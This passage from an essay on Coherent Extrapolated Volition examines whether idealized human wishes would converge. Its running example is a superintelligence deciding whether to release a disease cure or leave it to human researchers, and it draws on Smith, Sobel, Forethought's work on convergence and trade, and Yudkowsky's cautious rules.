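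For example, suppose a drug helps either 70% or 30% of patients. Ruth is 90% sure of the higher figure and Martin is 90% sure of the lower one, so she puts the chance that it will help the next patient at 66% and he puts it at 34%. The drug then helps 14 of the next 20 patients. Ruth is now 99.99% sure of the higher figure and Martin is 99% sure of it, and both put the chance for the next patient at about 70%.

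This is encouraging for idealization, since much of the disagreement about a superintelligence concerns facts, such as how soon people would find the cure by themselves. But suppose that Ruth and Martin now agree about all the facts. Both believe that leaving the cure to human researchers would cost patients 30,000 years of life, and that it would give 10,000 researchers ten years of work that people really need. Ruth thinks a year of such work is worth an extra month of life, and Martin thinks it is worth six months. The work is then worth

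Ruth: 10,000 × 10 × 1/12 ≈ 8,300 years of life

Martin: 10,000 × 10 × 1/2 = 50,000 years of life.

Ruth wants the AI to release the cure and Martin wants it to hold back, although they agree on how likely each outcome is.

The theorems might still apply if there is a fact about what needed work is worth and Ruth and Martin simply give it different probabilities. But Martin changed his mind about the drug because he saw something that was more likely if the drug was good. It is hard to think of anything he could observe that would be more likely if needed work were worth one month than if it were worth six.

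### Would fully rational people want the same things?

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, the philosopher Michael Smith claimed that fully rational people would converge in their desires. He meant people who have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberate correctly, and have coherent desires. He also thought that if they would not converge, nobody would have any reason to do anything. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, found this hard to take seriously, since he likes chocolate ice cream and thinks this gives him a reason to choose it whatever other rational people want.

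Smith did not expect everyone to like the same things. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. Similarly, fully rational people might all agree that those who enjoy climbing should climb and those who prefer sitting in a garden should sit in a garden.

Sobel points out that this works only for tastes. He borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he does not want to be cruel even if he someday comes to want it. Smith's rational people would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and also share those ideals.

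People who disagree about whether a superintelligence should hold back may disagree about whether the love of difficulty is just a taste. If it is, an AI could finish mathematics once people stopped enjoying it, and nobody would lose anything. Yudkowsky's wish not to become a happy blob seems to be more than a taste, since he would presumably keep it even if he learned how much he would enjoy being one.

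Agreement can also be too vague to be useful. In Sobel's example, two people might both want to play the same Rolling Stones album very loud, or they might both just want to hear some music. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but the AI couldn't tell from this whether to release the cure.

Smith's main evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that people have often come to agree for bad reasons, because someone had the facts wrong, the losing side was in no position to object, or the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. The people involved also usually shared a moral vocabulary, and often a religion. To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

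Smith's claim covers every possible rational being, whereas CEV requires agreement only among people now alive, who have similar brains and share basic needs such as food. So CEV could succeed even if Smith was wrong, but its supporters can't rely on his historical evidence any more than he could.

A blog post called *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by arguing that fully coherent desires have just as much reason to converge as fully coherent beliefs that people can reach by thought alone. How promising this comparison is depends on the field we have in mind. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs line by line, but philosophers, who also rely largely on thought, have disagreed about free will for about two thousand years.

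Smith has since abandoned his own argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he describes two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's arguments carefully and revises his own views until they are coherent, but they still end up with different moral theories and different desires. To say which of them had reasoned badly, Smith would already need to know what is worth wanting, which he had hoped to learn from what good reasoners agree on.

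Smith now argues from what it takes to be a good agent. An ideal agent reliably does what it has reason to do, which is difficult if it lacks the necessary abilities or if others interfere. He concludes that ideal agents would all want everyone to be helped, meaning that everyone has the ability to learn and to fulfil their desires, and would all want not to interfere with anyone. When these two desires conflict, an ideal agent has to balance them. If he is right, idealized people would all care about both the patients and people's freedom to run their own lives, but they might still weigh the two as differently as Ruth and Martin do.

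### Ten metres and a hundred miles

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine convergence in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI will change the world. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold accurate views about what makes the future good and be motivated to act on them. They think this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions, though they give no probability.

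They accept that people with very different values now agree that health, wealth and freedom are important. But they think this is largely because these things are useful for almost any purpose. A person who cares only about pleasure and a person who cares only about satisfying preferences will both vote for a new hospital. Once an AI has made everyone healthy, the first may want people to spend their lives in undisturbed bliss, and the second may see very little good in that.

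They also point out that people have not reflected much yet. Two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot must be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be almost anywhere. If each took one-metre steps in random directions, they would typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and 141 metres apart after 10,000. But if both were walking down into the same valley, a longer walk would bring them closer together. People's views are fairly close now, but we can infer little from this about where long reflection would take them, and the walking comparison can't show whether reflection would draw their views together.

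Forethought considers what could make people's views converge on reflection. If there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, idealized people might all discover them. But those truths could be so strange that people would not care to act on them. If there are no such truths, the result depends on each person's way of reflecting, and people differ in how much they value consistency or trust their first reactions. Carlsmith raised a similar difficulty about choosing a method of reflection.

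People may also refuse to follow their idealized selves. You might suspect that after thousands of years of thought you could no longer justify spending more on your partner than on a stranger, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. An AI following CEV would have to ask whether you wanted your affection for your partner to count before it stopped you from buying the present.

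However, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a much harder task than agreeing about one disease. They assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, so people could agree about nearly everything and still end up outside that range. Even two convinced utilitarians might disagree about which of a vast number of possible experiences is best, and so about what to do with a galaxy. Forethought allows that people with different values may share top priorities, such as curing easily curable diseases, and disagree only about things much further down their lists.

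### A bargain between relief and challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering. Both think the world is better for it, though neither has changed the other's mind. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary wishes could have the Milky Way, and people who wanted to create as much wellbeing as possible could have all the other galaxies within reach.

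People who want relief and people who want challenge could make a similar bargain, since they often care about different problems. Suppose each side has 100 points to divide between disease and everything else. Those who want relief give 90 points to having the AI cure diseases and 10 to having it solve the other problems. Those who want challenge give 30 points to keeping the diseases for human researchers and 70 to keeping the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

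| What the AI does | People who want relief | People who want challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything | 100 | 0 |
| Leaves everything to people | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin between the two | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| Cures diseases and leaves the rest | 90 | 70 |

Both sides do better with the bargain than with the coin toss. Under the bargain, the AI would treat urgent harms and other problems differently even if nobody thought this was right in principle. The two sides could also trade over time, because Forethought expects some people to care much more than others about when they get what they want. The AI might work very fast for a year to help people suffering now, and then do very little for the next ten thousand years.

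Trade works less well when both sides care most about the same thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who value worship but believe in different gods. Either could probably make a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other. A researcher who has devoted her life to one disease and a patient dying of it are in a similar position, because work on a different disease would satisfy neither of them.

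The terms of a bargain also depend on what happens if it fails. The researchers can demand a lot if the patients stay ill until everyone agrees, but the patients have the stronger position if the AI releases the cure when talks break down. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats, for instance from someone who doesn't care about animals and demands money in exchange for not mistreating them.

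Arbital describes an extreme case, which Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if people can't agree, a randomly chosen person gets to decide everything. Suppose also that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. Even if the other 99% would all create a heaven, everyone else can expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

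which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand practically the whole future in return for leaving the others alone. Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to start negotiations from there.

### Would people at least agree about hunger?

If people's wishes are more likely to converge on obvious needs, as Yudkowsky guesses, the AI might not need a bargain to address the worst problems.

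He has some reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because one of them has the facts wrong, or because of feelings they would rather not have. He also thinks that kindness adds up in a way that hatred does not. The wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other. Patients with a hundred different diseases could all support curing the sick, whereas a hundred research teams might each want the AI to leave a different disease alone.

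These are reasons to expect agreement, but no one has checked whether it would occur by extrapolating even one person's wishes in the way he describes, let alone comparing those of billions. A need may also seem less obvious after people reflect on it, as healthy people's views of paralysis suggest.

Arbital's example of giving pizza to starving people shows only that it is possible to help people whose wishes are inconsistent. Hungry people can tell us today that they want to eat, so we don't need to know what they would want after fifty years of reflection. The example also doesn't show that everyone else would, on reflection, want the AI to be the one to feed them.

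The guess would be hard to test even with a working AI. If people's improved wishes seemed to agree about nothing, Arbital suggests that the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of those wishes and should think again. This is reasonable advice, but it means they would blame a failure on the definition and keep believing that people agree. If they tried enough definitions, one might appear to work by accident. If each bad definition independently had a 10% chance of appearing to work, the chance of at least one false success would be 27% after three tries and 72% after twelve. Arbital warns against a dozen tries because the last definition would probably still have hidden flaws.

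Better evidence would come from fixing the definition in advance and then comparing many courses of reflection for many people, not just the chemist. Until someone can do this, agreement about even the most obvious needs remains a plausible conjecture.

### Listening for "no"

If the AI does all this and finds that people's improved wishes about the cure still conflict, Yudkowsky's cautious rules would have it keep options open and require less agreement for "no" than for "yes". To show why "no" should be easier, he imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they already have, but he doesn't think it should fill our lives with cheesecake.

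Whether these rules favour restraint depends on which question the AI asks. If it asks whether to release the cure, the rules make it easier for the researchers to say no, because release is a large and specific step that would need broad agreement, and a determined minority might be able to stop it. But the disease is also something that happens to people, and the AI would be preventing it. If the AI asks whether to let the disease continue, the patients can more easily say no. To apply the rules fairly, an AI would first have to decide which question it was answering.

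Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky takes these rules out of the AI's starting instructions. He says he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a nice place for them to live. The rules might suit the nice place, but people might find them almost impossible to remove if they were part of the starting instructions.

Suppose the AI may change its rules only when 90% of people's improved wishes agree, and 80% of people would like to lower this figure to 70%. The change fails, even though 80% would be enough under the rule they want. Yudkowsky calls this "inertial mud". He thinks a strong enough majority might have to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, including any requirement to compromise. He would allow the cautious rules back into the starting instructions only if they didn't cause this kind of problem.

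So CEV in its final 2004 form does not require the AI to hold back whenever people disagree, though people might choose such a rule for themselves. If the AI can't find anything that humankind wants, Yudkowsky would have it fail visibly and safely, and perhaps shut down. Humanity would then be no worse off than if nobody had built the AI, but the patients would still be ill.

### What waiting closes off

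A patient who dies while the AI withholds a cure loses every option, including siding with the researchers. Waiting is therefore less cautious than it seems, even though releasing the cure would permanently end the researchers' chance to find it first.

A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that people will eventually decide they want the cure released, and suppose that they will decide within a year. If the AI releases it now and they decide they would rather have found it themselves, they lose the discovery, which we can call *D*. If the AI waits and they decide they wanted the cure, they lose *L*, the harm to patients during that year. Waiting is better on average only if

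(1 − p) × D > p × L.

If *p* is 80%, waiting is justified only if the discovery matters four times as much as a year of the patients' suffering and deaths. Even if *p* is 50%, the discovery has to matter more than the suffering and deaths. For a theorem that nobody needs, *L* is close to zero, so the AI should wait even if it is fairly sure that people will want the answer.

The AI could not do this calculation neutrally, because Ruth and Martin would disagree about how large *D* is. The calculation also assumes that a year is enough. If people are still arguing when the year is over, more patients will have died and the AI will face the same choice again.

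There may be a better way of keeping options open than doing nothing. The AI could give patients a treatment that stopped the disease from getting worse, without curing it or revealing a cure. The researchers could keep looking for the cure, and the patients would still be alive when people decided.

### Letting people choose for themselves

People could also avoid many of these disagreements by each deciding for themselves. One patient could accept a cure while another, who thought illness gave life its depth, refused it. Communities could choose too, so that an AI solved every problem in one city and left a nearby valley alone.

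This works well for tastes, but much less well for people with ideals. A commenter on Arbital points out that many people have wishes about the world as well as about their own lives, and that such wishes almost inevitably conflict. If a woman wants nobody to die of the disease, the AI won't satisfy her by curing only her, and permission to ignore the AI's discoveries won't be enough for a man who wants humanity to earn its own.

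Yudkowsky considers an AI that would give each person their own extrapolated wish, but rejects it as a starting point because nobody could later change the rules for how those wishes affect each other. The programmers would therefore have to get the rules exactly right the first time. If people instead start by deciding together, they can still choose later to let everyone go their own way.

Christian Rovner answered Yudkowsky that libertarianism means not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he would be wrong to build an AI that allowed any coercion, but he was no longer sure it was.

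Children are the hardest case for individual choice. Yudkowsky suspects that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old baby's wishes separately from everyone else's, it might find nothing in them about becoming an ordinary human being. The expectation that the baby will become one comes from its genes and parents. The AI might then turn the baby into some kind of strange super-infant, which would horrify most adults. He asks people who worry about the tyranny of the majority whether they are sure they don't want a tyranny of 95% in a case like this. He raises the same problem about people with Alzheimer's disease.

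Suppose a girl in the valley catches malaria. Her parents chose to live without the AI, but she didn't, and she may die before she is old enough to move to the city. The AI could treat all children and let only adults refuse. Her parents might object that they can't pass on a life of self-reliance if a machine looks after their daughter whenever she is in trouble. That is a fair complaint if the AI does her homework or picks her up every time she falls, but it is a poor reason to let her die. If she lives, she can decide at eighteen whether she agrees with them.

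Other problems can't be divided between the city and the valley. If half of humanity wanted the AI to stop the climate from warming tonight, and the other half wanted people to do it themselves, the AI could not satisfy both, because they share one atmosphere. The two halves might still agree to have the AI keep the temperature steady for fifty years while people worked out how to manage without it.
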